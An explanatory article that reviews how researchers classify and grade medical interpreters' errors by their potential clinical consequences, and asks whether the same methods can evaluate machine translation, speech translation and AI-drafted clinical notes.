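# Grading machine translation and summarization errors by their consequences, using error categories from medical interpreting

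## Interpreters, language models and the errors they make

Medical interpreters translate speech between patients and clinicians who share no language. A 2003 study of recorded paediatric visits set categories for their mistakes, and researchers have since sorted mistakes by type and judged whether each could have affected the patient's care. Language models now do some of the same work. They translate discharge instructions, interpret conversations aloud and write up consultations. Their mistakes include unsupported statements, known as hallucinations. It is an open question whether the interpreting researchers' method can grade the models' errors too. Answering it requires comparing people with machines, both in clinics and in legal settings, where a wrong word can lose someone a case.

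Hospitals are already deciding when to use interpreters and when to use translation tools. A large Dublin hospital wants a tool for urgent moments and for short appointments in which patients answer quick questions about their medical histories, as Echo Live reported in *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times last year* (2026). Monash Health, an Australian hospital network, announced a trial in *Partnering to develop and rollout world-leading AI language translation tool in hospitals* (2026), and will keep professional interpreters especially for complex care and sensitive conversations. Both plans divide the work roughly by how demanding the conversation is. That seems a sensible start, but a translation error could cause serious harm even in a quick question about medical history, such as "Are you allergic to any medicines?"

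### Three tasks and two kinds of interpreter

The State of Oregon's *What are "language assistance services"?* uses "translation" for converting written language and "interpretation" for converting spoken or signed language, though people often use the two words interchangeably. A translator can reread a draft against the original, but an interpreter usually gets only one pass before the next sentence comes.

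Summarization is a third task, and it need not involve a second language. A doctor who writes a discharge summary, or a model that drafts a note from a recorded consultation, turns a long source into a short text. In translation and interpreting, anything missing from the output is an omission. But a good summary leaves out most of its source on purpose, so a rater can call something an omission only after deciding that the reader needed it.

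A professional interpreter is a person paid to interpret, but training and certification vary from one study to the next. An ad hoc interpreter is an untrained person who fills in, such as a nurse, a social worker or a relative, sometimes the patient's child. According to a 2026 review, *Linguistic Barriers in U.S. Neuropsychological Assessment*, professionals interpreted in only 15% of American medical encounters involving a language barrier around the mid-1990s. Ad hoc interpreters covered 39%, and the other 46% had no interpreter. In some regions, ad hoc interpreters still handled up to half of interpreted encounters in the early 2010s, though their use has since declined.

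US federal rules now restrict the use of children and unqualified adults as interpreters in health care. Under *§ 92.201 Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a covered health provider may rely on a child only temporarily in an emergency. It may rely on an unqualified adult in an emergency, or when the patient asks for that person in private with a qualified interpreter present. *§ 92.4 Definitions* requires a qualified interpreter to work accurately and impartially, "without changes, omissions, or additions", and to preserve the speaker's tone and emotional level.

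Nobody in the recordings meets that standard for long, so it is of little use for ranking interpreters against each other or against a machine. Whether a machine does better than people also depends on which people it is compared with. A system that is worse than a trained professional may still be better than a frightened twelve-year-old interpreting, or no interpreter at all.

### How the machines translate

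*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (Stap, 2026) describes the two main kinds of translation model. A neural machine translation system is a single network trained on parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations. Language pairs like English and German have millions of these sentence pairs, while others have a few thousand or fewer. The network produces a translation word by word, and the probability of each word depends on the source sentence and the words already produced. A large language model learns mainly from huge amounts of ordinary text, most of it in English and other well-documented languages, and learns enough from it to translate on request. Developers can then train it further on parallel text. In Stap's experiments, this improved general translation quality but made the models worse at controlling formality and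 at translating whole documents.

The practical difference is that a language model does more than translate, and each additional task brings its own kinds of error. Briva-Iglesias (2026), in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, warns of tools that people take for translation assistants but that also start to summarize, simplify or prioritize without the user fully noticing.

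Translating speech takes more steps than translating text. In the usual design, called a cascade, a recognition model transcribes the speech, a translation model translates the transcript, and a synthesis model reads the result aloud. Human interpreters sometimes work in a chain too. In relay interpreting, one person interprets from, say, an indigenous language into Spanish, and a second interprets from Spanish into English. The second interpreter can ask the first what she meant. In a cascade, the translation model receives only the transcript and cannot correct a transcription error, as *Listening or Reading?* (2025) points out. When an error passes from one stage to the next, this is called propagation.

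In *VākQA* (2026), a test of spoken factual questions in Telugu, a recognition model misheard the word for ringworm as a similar-sounding but unrelated word. The answering model had replied "fungus" when given the correct text, but replied "heat" when given the faulty transcript. Most of the misheard words, however, evidently did not affect the answer. The recognizer's word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript) was about 30%, but only 11.9% of the questions got a worse answer from the transcripts than from correct text, and 4.8% got a better one.

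Some newer designs try to avoid the problem. End-to-end models translate speech into speech in one system, while others write a transcript first but keep access to the audio as they translate. Neither the cascade nor the end-to-end model is clearly better overall. Koudounas, Futami and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models*, compared 1,248 combinations of system and language. The best and worst differed by more than 30% in how natural the speech sounded and how well it preserved the speaker's voice, but by only a few points in translation quality.

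In a hospital, the chain can be even longer. An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation, identifies who is speaking and drafts the medical note with a language model. When the patient speaks through an interpreter, human or machine, the scribe transcribes the interpreted version, so any error in it can end up in the record. Briva-Iglesias argues for testing such chains from end to end, because acceptable performance at one stage does not guarantee an accurate final note.

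The federal rule requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation when accuracy is essential. This works for a discharge sheet, but in a live conversation the patient hears the translation before anyone can review it.

### Why hallucination is only part of the problem

Some researchers define "hallucination" more broadly than others. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), a collection of machine translations in 18 language directions with errors marked by hand, limits the term to output with information completely unrelated to the input. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) applies it to any failure by a language model to follow the instruction to translate, including refusing or replying in the wrong language. The most useful definition for both translations and summaries, model output that its source does not support, falls between these two. Some studies call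 this fabrication.

A statement in a model's output is a hallucination if the source doesn't support it, even if the statement is true. Suppose nobody mentioned allergies during a consultation, but the model's note reads "no known drug allergies". That line is a hallucination even if the patient has no allergies, and the next doctor to read it will assume somebody asked.

This definition of hallucination covers only what the model wrote, so it misses omissions. Dale and colleagues treat omissions as a separate failure for this reason, and say that both hallucinations and omissions tend to be catastrophic. The definition would also miss many of the errors human interpreters make. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* (Kwan, Jeemi and colleagues, 2023), a review of 37 hospital studies, reports that omissions were the most common errors in recorded encounters.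 Because omissions don't count toward a hallucination rate, a model could bring its rate down to zero by writing very little.

### The five types of interpreter error

Research on interpreting starts from a sorting that has room for both problems. The examples below are invented.

| Type | What it means | The speaker's words | The interpreter's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Something in the source is missing | "Take one tablet twice a day, with food." | "Take one tablet twice a day." |
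| Addition | The output has something the source does not contain | "My knee hurts." | "My knee hurts and it's swollen." |
| Substitution | Something different replaces part of the source | "Come back in two weeks." | "Come back in two months." |
| Editorialization | The interpreter's own view appears as the speaker's | "Surgery is one option." | "Surgery is one option, and you'd be foolish to refuse it." |
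| False fluency | A wrong word, or one that does not exist in the target language | "Are you embarrassed?" | A Spanish question with *embarazada*, which means "pregnant" |

The categories overlap somewhat. An editorialization is also an addition, but what it adds is an opinion. The *embarazada* mistake replaces one meaning with another, as a substitution does, but it comes from a poor grasp of the language, whereas an interpreter who says "months" for "weeks" may know both words well. KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps*, a 2012 report on recordings from two American emergency departments, includes a real case of false fluency, the use of "ear-o" for *oreja*, the Spanish word for ear. Clinicians also commit false fluency when they try to speak the patient's language themselves.

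### From counting errors to judging them

If one interpreter omits "Good morning, thanks for coming in" and another omits "Are you allergic to any medicines?", a raw count gives each of them one error. The first omission makes the visit slightly less courteous. After the second, the doctor may take the missing answer for a no and prescribe penicillin to someone it could kill. *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients*, a 2020 systematic review, lists omitted questions about drug allergies among the consequential errors that researchers found in recorded visits.

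Machine output has the same problem. Briva-Iglesias contrasts a slightly awkward style with an omitted dosage, and wants evaluators to weight errors by their potential clinical consequence. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes safety tests in which good results elsewhere cannot make up for a critical failure. In Hussein's hypothetical case, missing one warning sign could be enough to keep a Somali-language system for following up surgical patients out of use, despite a good average. Hussein presents the scheme as an untested proposal, but it adds an alternative to counting or weighting errors, since some errors might justify rejecting a system outright.

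Error rate, severity, potential consequence and observed harm are different measures that are easy to confuse. An error rate is the number of errors divided by a chosen denominator. Severity is a grade for how bad a single error is, based on either how much the meaning changed or how much damage the change could do. These two grades can differ. Mishearing "fifty milligrams" as "fifteen milligrams" is a small slip that leaves the patient with less than a third of the dose, while a badly garbled remark about the weather does no harm. Potential consequence is a rater's judgement that an error could affect care or a legal outcome, whether or not it did. Observed harm is an injury, a loss or a changed decision that is known to have happened.

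Many errors have potential consequences but no actual ones, for example because the patient mentions the allergy later or the pharmacist asks again. A recording of the visit ends too early to show whether an error had actual consequences. Studies of observed harm often find the injury but not the sentence that led to it. An older case commentary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), *language barrier*, cited a finding that Spanish-speaking children in hospital whose care involved a request for an interpreter had more than double the odds of serious medical events. This finding concerns the language barrier as a whole and does not separate interpreters' mistakes from cases where no interpreter came. AHRQ also noted that there was little research on language barriers as a cause of medical errors.

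Every rate also needs a denominator, the thing that errors are counted against. The recordings in the KFF Health News report covered 57 visits and contained 1,884 errors, 18% of them with potential consequences. The same data give about 33 errors per visit, roughly six of which could have affected care, which may sound less tolerable than an 18% share.

The share of errors judged consequential also depends on how many trivial errors the raters record. Recording every dropped "um" lowers the share without making patients any safer. In a 2019 emergency-department study, *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, raters judged about half of all errors important, against 22% for ad hoc interpreters in an earlier American study. The 2019 study attributes the gap to a different mix of ad hoc interpreters. That may be right, but differences in how many trivial errors the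 raters recorded could also contribute.

Evaluators of machine output often count errors per word, per sentence or per document, which makes a direct comparison with interpreters harder. If 5% of sentences contain an error, a discharge sheet of twenty sentences has one error on average, though the rate can sound low. The share of errors that are consequential can also mislead. Suppose an interpreter makes 30 errors in a visit, a tenth of them consequential, and a machine makes four, half of them consequential. The machine has the higher share, but its patient faces two consequential errors and the interpreter's patient faces three. Their relative safety then depends on the harm profile, which is how the errors spread across types and levels of severity.

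## The 2003 study of interpreted paediatric visits

Researchers were recording medical interpreters decades before 2003, but they rarely explained how they decided what was an error. In *Research and methodology in healthcare interpreting*, Pöchhacker gives the example of Price, who analysed psychiatric interviews at a hospital in Fiji in 1975. Price separated mistranslations caused by carelessness from those caused by poor English, and Pöchhacker does not see how anyone could tell the two apart consistently. In 1988 Ebden and colleagues reported on four filmed consultations in which relatives interpreted for Gujarati-speaking patients. Between a quarter and half of the doctor's questions were mistranslated or not translated at all, yet the conversations seemed fairly normal to the doctors. Ebden and colleagues also gave no rule for telling a mistranslation from a fair paraphrase.

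Flores, Laws, Mayo and colleagues (2003) did set out their rules, in *Errors in Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences in Pediatric Encounters*.

The visits took place in the paediatric outpatient clinic of an American teaching hospital, as part of a larger project that taped 153 visits. In 13 of them, an interpreter worked between a Spanish-speaking family and an English-speaking clinician. This was a convenience sample, so the visits were not chosen at random. Three bilingual experts checked the transcripts, which came to about 50,000 words.

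A hospital interpreter worked in six of the visits. In the other seven, a nurse, a social worker or the patient's 11-year-old sibling interpreted. The hospital interpreters were professionals only in that the hospital paid them. White and Laws (2009) describe them as uncertified in *Role Exchange in Medical Interpretation*, which appears to use the same recordings, and Pöchhacker notes that the interpreters had little or no training.

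### What counted as an error

Flores and colleagues took omission, addition and substitution from Barik's categories, which came from research on simultaneous interpreting. They added editorialization and false fluency, which are more relevant to clinics than to conferences. A nurse who interprets may insert her own views about the treatment, and a doctor who learned some Spanish at school may be tempted to use it.

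The researchers did not count it as an error when an interpreter departed from the speaker's exact words to explain medical jargon, find an equivalent for an idiom or clarify something cultural. They also did not count speaking up on the patient's behalf as an error. Turning "otitis media" into "ear infection" would therefore not be an error, although the words don't match.

These exemptions reflect a view of what interpreters are for. *Interpreting in healthcare*, a review of ethical issues in the health literature, distinguishes the conduit, who passes on everything unchanged, from the cultural broker and the patient advocate. It found 101 publications that discussed the conduit role, 58 the broker and 53 the advocate, and most of them described the conduit role as incompatible with the other two. A coder who accepted only the conduit role would have found more errors on the same tapes.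 Anyone who uses the categories on machine output has to decide whether the same exemptions should apply.

The line between advocacy and editorialization is hard to draw. An interpreter who tells a mother that she is entitled to ask about side effects is advocating for her. One interpreter in the recordings told a mother not to answer personal questions, and Flores and colleagues listed this among the errors that could affect care. In *Role exchange in medical interpretation*, Laws and White (2006) found that interpreters did something other than interpret in 29.8% of all segments, mostly without making this clear to both sides. Some of this was innocent, such as teaching the clinician Spanish or chatting with the mother. But nurses and the social worker also misrepresented the doctor's advice or the family's requests, apparently because they preferred their own judgement.

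### The test for potential consequences

An error had a potential clinical consequence if it altered, or could have altered, at least one of five things:

- the history of the present illness
- the child's past medical history
- tests or treatment
- the parent's understanding of the child's condition
- plans for future visits, including referrals to specialists

The fourth item is the broadest, because almost any error in relaying a medical statement to a parent could change what she understands, whether or not it changes what she does. There is good reason to include it, since the parent gives the medicine at home and decides when to come back. But it also makes the test easy to meet, which may partly explain why so many errors met it.

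Some of the errors would have met a much stricter test. An interpreter left out a question about drug allergies. In other cases, interpreters omitted the dose, frequency and duration of an antibiotic, leaving the mother without instructions for giving it. When a clinician prescribed hydrocortisone, a steroid cream, for a rash on a baby's face, the interpreter added that it had to go on the whole body. Another mother was told to put amoxicillin in both of her child's ears. Amoxicillin is an antibiotic that children swallow, so if she had followed that instruction, a child with an ear infection would have gone without treatment.

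Flores and colleagues judged only whether each error could have consequences. A wrong date for a routine check-up could therefore be put in the same category as the omitted question about allergies. The counts below show how many errors could have mattered, but not how serious each could have been.

### Shares and totals

The 13 visits contained 396 errors, or about 30 per visit. Omissions made up 52% of them, false fluency 16%, substitutions 13%, editorializations 10% and additions 8%. Of all the errors, 63% had potential consequences.

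In the study's best-known result, 77% of the errors in visits with ad hoc interpreters had potential consequences, compared with 53% in visits with hospital interpreters. The counts behind these percentages do not support the conclusion that patients were safer with the hospital's interpreters.

| | Hospital interpreters | Ad hoc interpreters |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 6 | 7 |
| All errors | 231 | 165 |
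| Errors with potential consequences | 123 (53%) | 127 (77%) |
| Errors without potential consequences | 108 | 38 |
| All errors per visit | 38.5 | 23.6 |
| Errors with potential consequences per visit | 20.5 | 18.1 |
| Errors without potential consequences per visit | 18.0 | 5.4 |
| Errors with potential consequences per 1,000 words | about 5.2 | about 5.0 |

Families faced an average of 20.5 potentially consequential errors per visit with a hospital interpreter and 18.1 with an ad hoc interpreter. Relative to the number of words in the transcripts, the two groups' rates were almost equal. The hospital interpreters made more than three times as many harmless errors per visit, which lowered the potentially consequential share of their errors to 53%.

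At most, the totals show that patients in the two groups faced similar numbers of errors that could have affected their care. It would be equally wrong to conclude that the ad hoc interpreters were safer, because seventeen additional consequential errors across their seven visits would have reversed the order.

The figures for the hospital interpreters also include mistakes made by clinicians, who committed 76% of the false fluency errors in those interpreters' six visits. False fluency accounted for 16% of the errors in all 13 visits, or about 63. Even if all 63 occurred in the six visits with hospital interpreters, clinicians made no more than about 48 of them. Removing those 48 lowers the interpreters' total from 231 to 183. The share of their errors with potential consequences could then be between 41%, if all of the clinicians' mistakes had potential consequences, and 67%, if none did.

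In the first case the interpreters would have made only 12 or 13 consequential errors per visit, fewer than the 18.1 in the ad hoc visits. The near-tie may therefore make the hospital interpreters look worse than they were. The totals per visit are the right measure of how often a mother is misled, since the wrong word for a symptom misleads her equally whoever used it, but a hospital deciding whom to employ needs to know who made each mistake.

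How the coders counted omissions may also have favoured the ad hoc interpreters. Suppose a nurse and a mother talk for a minute and the nurse tells the doctor only "She says he's fine." A coder could record one omission, or one for each fact the doctor never heard. Campbell, Quincy and colleagues (2013) call this the unitization problem in *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews*. When a text has no natural units, two coders may divide it differently and get different counts even if they agree about everything in it. If each skipped exchange counts as one omission, an interpreter who skips whole exchanges could end up with fewer errors than one who attempts every sentence and gets several slightly wrong.

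Laws, who had worked on the 2003 study, and other researchers then reanalysed the same 13 visits using a different unit. *A new method for evaluating the quality of medical interpretation* (2004) divides the transcripts into segments, each a continuous stretch of talk in one language together with any translation of it. A skipped exchange counts as a segment without a translation, however many facts it contained. Of the segments that needed translating, 66.1% were untranslated or had substantial errors or omissions. Pöchhacker reports that 28.7% of the 1,211 graded segments were poor and 37.3% received the lowest grade, for a false translation or none.

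Longer segments were translated less well, which suggests that clinicians could have prevented some of the errors by pausing more often. With two-thirds of segments badly translated or not translated at all, the conversations seem mostly to have failed, although the rate of five consequential errors per 1,000 words on the same tapes suggests that they mostly worked.

### Whether other raters would have agreed

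Whether an error has a potential consequence is a matter of judgement, so it matters whether different raters agree. Three physicians each scored the same two transcripts, and their agreement on this judgement started at a kappa of 0.57.

Kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for luck. Two raters who answered yes or no at random would still agree some of the time, and kappa measures how far they did better than that:

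kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) give a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians assess 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. They agree on 17 recordings, or 85%. One labels six of the 20 abnormal and the other labels nine, so they would have agreed on about 52% if they had assigned those labels at random. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69. Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreements. A value of 0.69 means that the raters disagreed 31% as often as expected by chance.

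By the same reasoning, the kappa of 0.57 in the 2003 study means that the physicians disagreed 43% as often as chance would predict. If each of them judged about 63% of errors consequential, which was the share in the final results, any two would disagree by chance on about 47% of errors. They would then have actually disagreed on about 20%.

Pöchhacker puts the initial agreement at 60% on average and calls it unacceptably low. That would be fair if the figure were a plain percentage, because 60% would barely beat chance here. It seems rather harsh for a kappa of 0.57, but disagreement on one error in five is still a lot when the main finding is a percentage of errors.

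The physicians then discussed their differences, refined the rules and scored the same two transcripts again, reaching a kappa of 0.99. One author then coded the other eleven transcripts alone.

The 0.99 is weak evidence that the rules had become clear. The physicians had just talked through the disputed passages, so they could have agreed the second time by remembering what they had decided. In *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data*, Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues (2024) used simulated data to show that testing agreement repeatedly can inflate kappa. Campbell and colleagues distinguish reliability, where coders working separately choose the same code, from agreement, where they settle their differences by discussion. By their definitions, the 0.57 measures reliability and the 0.99 is closer to agreement. They also had moderate reliability and high agreement in their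 own project, which involved interviews about economic policy.

Campbell and colleagues had a better procedure for a project that would leave most of the coding to one person. They used a new transcript for each trial and went through eleven before they were satisfied. Flores and colleagues could have done something similar on a small scale by having the physicians score a third transcript without discussing it first. Leaving the rest to one coder is not unusual. Conry-Murray and colleagues did so in their survey of journal articles, but two of them had first coded a fifth of the sample separately and reached good agreement at the first attempt.

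Having one person code almost all the visits affects the overall figure of 63% most, because a stricter coder might have arrived at 50% and a more lenient one at 75%. The comparison between the groups is safer, because an overly strict or lenient standard would have shifted both groups in the same direction. However, the coder might have expected worse from a nurse or a child than from a hospital interpreter, and this bias is possible because a transcript often shows who is interpreting.

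### What 13 visits can show

Some findings do not depend on sample size. One omitted question about drug allergies shows that such an omission can happen with an interpreter present. The recordings also show that a paid interpreter did not guarantee an accurate conversation in this clinic. Visits with the hospital's own interpreters averaged 20 consequential errors, or at least 12 when the clinicians' false fluency is excluded.

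The percentages need more caution. Flores and colleagues tested the difference between 77% and 53% as though the 396 errors were independent, and found it statistically significant. But the errors came from only 13 visits. An interpreter who habitually drops dosages will do it several times in one visit, and those omissions all reflect the same habit. *Errors in the implementation, analysis, and reporting of randomization*, a guide for obesity and nutrition researchers, describes the same mistake, usually called pseudoreplication, in a trial that treated each participant's left and right limbs as separate cases.

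There may be even fewer than 13 batches. Laws and White mention one social worker, one family member and bilingual nurses among the interpreters, so fewer than seven people may have interpreted in the seven ad hoc visits.

A rough correction for this depends on how closely errors from the same visit resemble one another, on a scale from 0 (no more than errors from different visits) to 1 (all alike). At only 0.1, the 231 errors in the hospital interpreters' visits carry about as much information as 49 independent ones, and the 165 in the ad hoc visits about as much as 51. The difference between the groups would still be statistically significant at 0.1, but not at 0.2. Nobody knows the true value for these visits, so the difference in shares is plausible but much less certain than it would be if all 396 errors were independent.

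The study also has no comparison group of visits in which the doctor and parent spoke the same language. Parents forget dosages and doctors forget to ask about allergies in those visits too, so some of the 20 or so consequential errors in an interpreted visit may have done no more damage than an ordinary lapse. The evidence all comes from one clinic and one pair of languages. Spanish was the language American hospitals were most likely to have staff for, so families who spoke a rarer language could well have fared worse.

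The study's most serious limit is that its hospital interpreters had hardly any training, although people often cite the 77% and the 53% as evidence for trained interpreters. The study compared people whose job was to interpret with people who happened to be nearby, so it cannot show how well a trained interpreter would have done. Flores began to fill that gap in a larger 2012 follow-up, summarized by Kwan and colleagues, by recording how many hours of training the interpreters had.

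## Later recordings of human interpreters in clinics

The follow-up, *Errors of medical interpretation and their potential clinical consequences* (Flores, Abreu and Barone, 2012), analysed recordings of 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to the two largest paediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts. Professionals interpreted in 20 of the visits and ad hoc interpreters in 27. The other ten had no interpreter.

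Of the 1,884 errors, 18% had potential consequences. The share was 12% in visits with professional interpreters, 22% with ad hoc interpreters and 20% with no interpreter. Flores's summary in Physician's Weekly mentions a mix-up between tablespoons and teaspoons of medicine, a threefold difference in dose. In a case from Fox News' *Interpreters in ER may limit medical errors, study suggests*, a family friend told the doctor, without asking the mother, that the child took no medicines and had no drug allergies.

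If a doctor gives up on asking a question in Spanish, there is no mistranslation to count, so the 20% doesn't mean that having no interpreter is about as safe as having an untrained one.

### What the 2012 percentages mean

Each percentage is a share of one group's own errors, but some press reports got this wrong. A trade article, *Study: To minimize errors, rely on interpreters* (2012), attributed 2% of the consequential errors to the best-trained professionals, 12% to other professionals and 22% to ad hoc interpreters. Adding 20% for visits without an interpreter brings the total to only 56%, which leaves 44% of the errors unattributed.

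Other reports presented the shares as counts. KFF Health News wrote that ad hoc interpreters made nearly twice as many potentially significant errors as trained ones, and California Healthline's *Study Highlights Benefits of Trained Medical Interpreters* reported that trained interpreters made half as many. Neither claim follows from the shares alone.

They do allow a rough estimate of the totals. For the three groups to average 18%, professionals must have made around 700 of the 1,884 errors, or about 35 per visit. The other visits then averaged about 32. Families would have faced roughly four potentially consequential errors per visit with a professional and seven without one. Because the published percentages are rounded, the professionals' total could be from about 500 to 900, and at the top of that range their advantage in consequential errors almost disappears. Professionals probably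 made fewer consequential errors, but there is no sign that they made fewer errors overall.

Training seems to have made a larger difference. Professional interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors, compared with 33 for those with less. Of the better-trained group's errors, 2% had potential consequences, compared with 12% for the others. Years of experience made no significant difference.

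The 2% is based on only one or two errors. Professionals as a whole also had a share of 12%, which is possible only if the better-trained interpreters made no more than about a tenth of the professionals' errors, or around 70. Flores and colleagues suggest that requiring 100 hours of training might greatly reduce errors and their consequences. The gap between 12 and 33 errors gives that some support, but interpreters were not randomly assigned to long or short courses, and those who completed long ones may have been better to begin with.

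The difference in false fluency between professional and ad hoc interpreters reversed between the two studies. In 2003, false fluency accounted for 22% of errors with hospital interpreters and 9% with ad hoc interpreters. In 2012, according to Kwan and colleagues, it accounted for 13.6% of errors with professionals, 31.6% with ad hoc interpreters and 35.9% in visits with no interpreter.

The clinicians may explain much of this, because they produced most of the false fluency in visits with hospital interpreters in 2003. In 58% of those cases, the interpreter was out of the room or on the telephone. The high figure for visits without an interpreter in 2012 also fits this explanation.

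### Why the consequential share fell from 63% to 18%

The number of errors per visit barely changed between the two American studies, from about 30 to about 33, but the share with potential consequences fell by more than two-thirds. *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, a 2019 study of relatives interpreting in Tehran, suggested that the American studies had a different mix of ad hoc interpreters. That can't fully explain the drop, because the share fell just as steeply for paid interpreters, from 53% to 12%. Better training doesn't explain it either, since the share was also 12% for professionals with under 100 hours of training.

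The raters may have applied a stricter standard, which would lower the share in both groups. The setting could also explain the lower share, if conversations in an emergency department leave less room for consequential mistakes than clinic visits do, but that seems unlikely.

In a third study, *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance in the Medical Encounters*, Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues (2015) recorded 32 visits by Spanish-speaking adults to a public hospital clinic in California. Two internists, doctors who specialize in adult medicine, graded each error as clinically insignificant (1) or as mildly (2), moderately (3) or highly significant (4). The researchers had adapted this scale from one that also had a level for potentially life-threatening errors, but they dropped that level because they found none.

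Only 7.1% of the errors were moderately or highly significant, but the average grade was 1.67, so about half of the errors must have been mild. For example, if 7% of errors scored 3 (moderate), 53% scored 2 (mild) and 40% scored 1 (not significant), the average would be 1.67. Roughly 60% of the errors therefore had at least some potential significance.

The same errors could therefore give a rate of 60% or 7%, depending on whether mild ones count. The 60% figure is close to the 2003 figure of 63%, and the 2012 figure of 18% lies between 7% and 60%. A stricter standard could by itself explain the fall, even if people interpreted no better than before. The same raters would have to score both sets of recordings to determine whether it does.

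### Serious errors in the California visits

Nápoles and colleagues divided the talk into text units, each a continuous stretch of speech from a phrase to several paragraphs long. The coders did not know which kind of interpreter a visit had. They found errors in 54% of the units with ad hoc interpreters, 25% with professionals in the room and 23% with professionals by video. The professionals had completed a 40-hour course and passed a language examination, and the same staff worked in person and by video.

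The shares of errors that were moderately or highly significant were closer together, at 8% for ad hoc interpreters, 7% for video and 3% for professionals in the room. These differences could easily be due to chance. The paper reports the lower odds of a serious error for professionals in the room as statistically significant, but the confidence interval printed for that comparison includes zero. The interval also includes negative numbers, so it must be on a logarithmic scale, where zero means no difference.

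Patients with ad hoc interpreters still faced many more serious errors, because these interpreters made far more errors of every kind. They averaged 64 errors per visit, compared with 26 for professionals in the room and 19 for professionals on video. About five errors per visit were moderately or highly significant with an ad hoc interpreter, compared with about one with a professional. The ad hoc visits contained more talk, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. The 2003 study had found the opposite pattern, with similar error totals but different shares of serious errors. However, the ad hoc figures here come from only five visits, in which four adult children and a nurse interpreted.

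In many of the extra errors, an ad hoc interpreter answered a question instead of passing it on, as the family friend did in Massachusetts. The five original types have no separate category for this. It happened in 16% of ad hoc interpreters' text units and 1% of professionals'. A relative may well know the answer, but the doctor cannot tell whether it came from the patient.

Some types of error were also more dangerous than others. About 13% of substitutions were moderately or highly significant, compared with 6% of omissions. One doctor said that a patient could take two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter said every four, which raised the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) from four grams to six. But omissions were so common that they made up about 34 of the 62 moderately or highly significant errors, while substitutions made up 14. A hospital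 trying to prevent as much harm as possible might therefore start with omissions, even though an evaluator comparing single errors would rate a substitution as the greater risk.

The doctors in the room did not seem to notice the difference. On a five-point scale, they rated ad hoc interpreters 3.5 on average, in-person professionals 3.1, and professionals on video 3.4. But the internists who read the transcripts gave the ad hoc interpreters only 1.6 for conveying what the clinicians had said, about half the professionals' score.

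### Alterations that help

Some researchers count "alterations" instead of errors, because an interpreter can improve a conversation by changing what someone said. Pham and colleagues (2008) did this for ten conferences between intensive-care staff and patients' families at two hospitals in Washington State. The state-certified interpreters altered 322 of 583 passages, or 55%, as Kleinpell reports in *How Effective is Communication in the ICU*.

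Pallimed's *Alterations of content of family meetings by medical interpreters* (2008) reports that researchers judged 77% of the interpreters' alterations potentially significant. An alteration qualified if it could affect the goals of the meeting, which included building rapport and learning what the patient valued. Making a kind remark sound cold could therefore count. In a more obvious case, a doctor described a "very rapidly progressing cancer" and the interpreter told the family that it "starts gradually". About 93% of the significant alterations hindered the meeting's goals, and 7% helped.

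Jackson, Nguyen and colleagues (2011), in *Alterations in medical interpretation during routine primary care*, chose to study much easier conversations. They recorded 38 routine visits between patients and doctors who already knew each other at a clinic in the Pacific Northwest. The interpreters were hospital employees who had at least five years' service, had taken a 40-hour course and received regular supervision. They worked in Cantonese, Mandarin, Somali, Spanish and Vietnamese.

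The interpreters altered 31% of utterances. About 5% of all utterances contained a clinically significant alteration, and four out of five of these alterations were harmful. One patient described an itchy eye with a sticky discharge. The interpreter left out the discharge and added blurred vision, which could point the doctor to a different diagnosis. In one helpful case, a doctor recommended cataract surgery. The interpreter translated the recommendation word for word, then told the doctor that the real obstacle was money and that a social worker had been suggested.

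The most recent figures come from hospital rounds where staff discuss a child's care with the family. Parente, Robles and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Team Practices and Interpreter Alterations on Family-Centered Rounds*, coded 529 interpreted segments from ten such encounters with Spanish-speaking families. Interpreters altered 72% of the segments. Potentially harmful changes occurred in 29% of all segments and helpful ones in 9%.

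Whether an interpreter's change helps can depend on what the clinician is trying to do. *I Know Hyena. Do you Know Hyena?*, a study of interpreted dementia assessments, describes an assessment in which a questionnaire asked whether the patient had lost interest in their looks. The interpreter turned the question into a statement, "You no longer care about your looks", and the patient said no. The rewording might pass unnoticed in ordinary conversation, but in a test with fixed questions it means that the patient answered something other than the item being scored.

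An interpreter's helpful and harmful alterations should also be counted separately. Subtracting one from the other to get a single score is risky because a helpful change may not make up for a harmful one. For example, telling a patient where to find the laboratory does not inform the doctor of a symptom the interpreter left out.

### Pain stories in Hmong

Most of this research counts errors in short stretches of speech, so it can miss what happens when an interpreter condenses a patient's longer story. Ta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation inaccuracies in pain communication between Hmong patients and clinicians*, examined 93 stories about pain from 27 primary-care visits in Wisconsin. They divided each story into the smallest units of talk that do something on their own, such as reporting a symptom. The patients produced 729 of these units and the interpreters 353.

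An interpreter can use fewer units without losing information, since one sentence can carry the content of two. But in one case the interpreter left out the patient's main complaint, even though each interpreted sentence was roughly true. The patient said three times that pain kept her from sleeping. The interpreter told the doctor that she got up to massage the sore places and that this helped her fall asleep. The doctor replied that the massage sounded helpful and never addressed the sleep problem.

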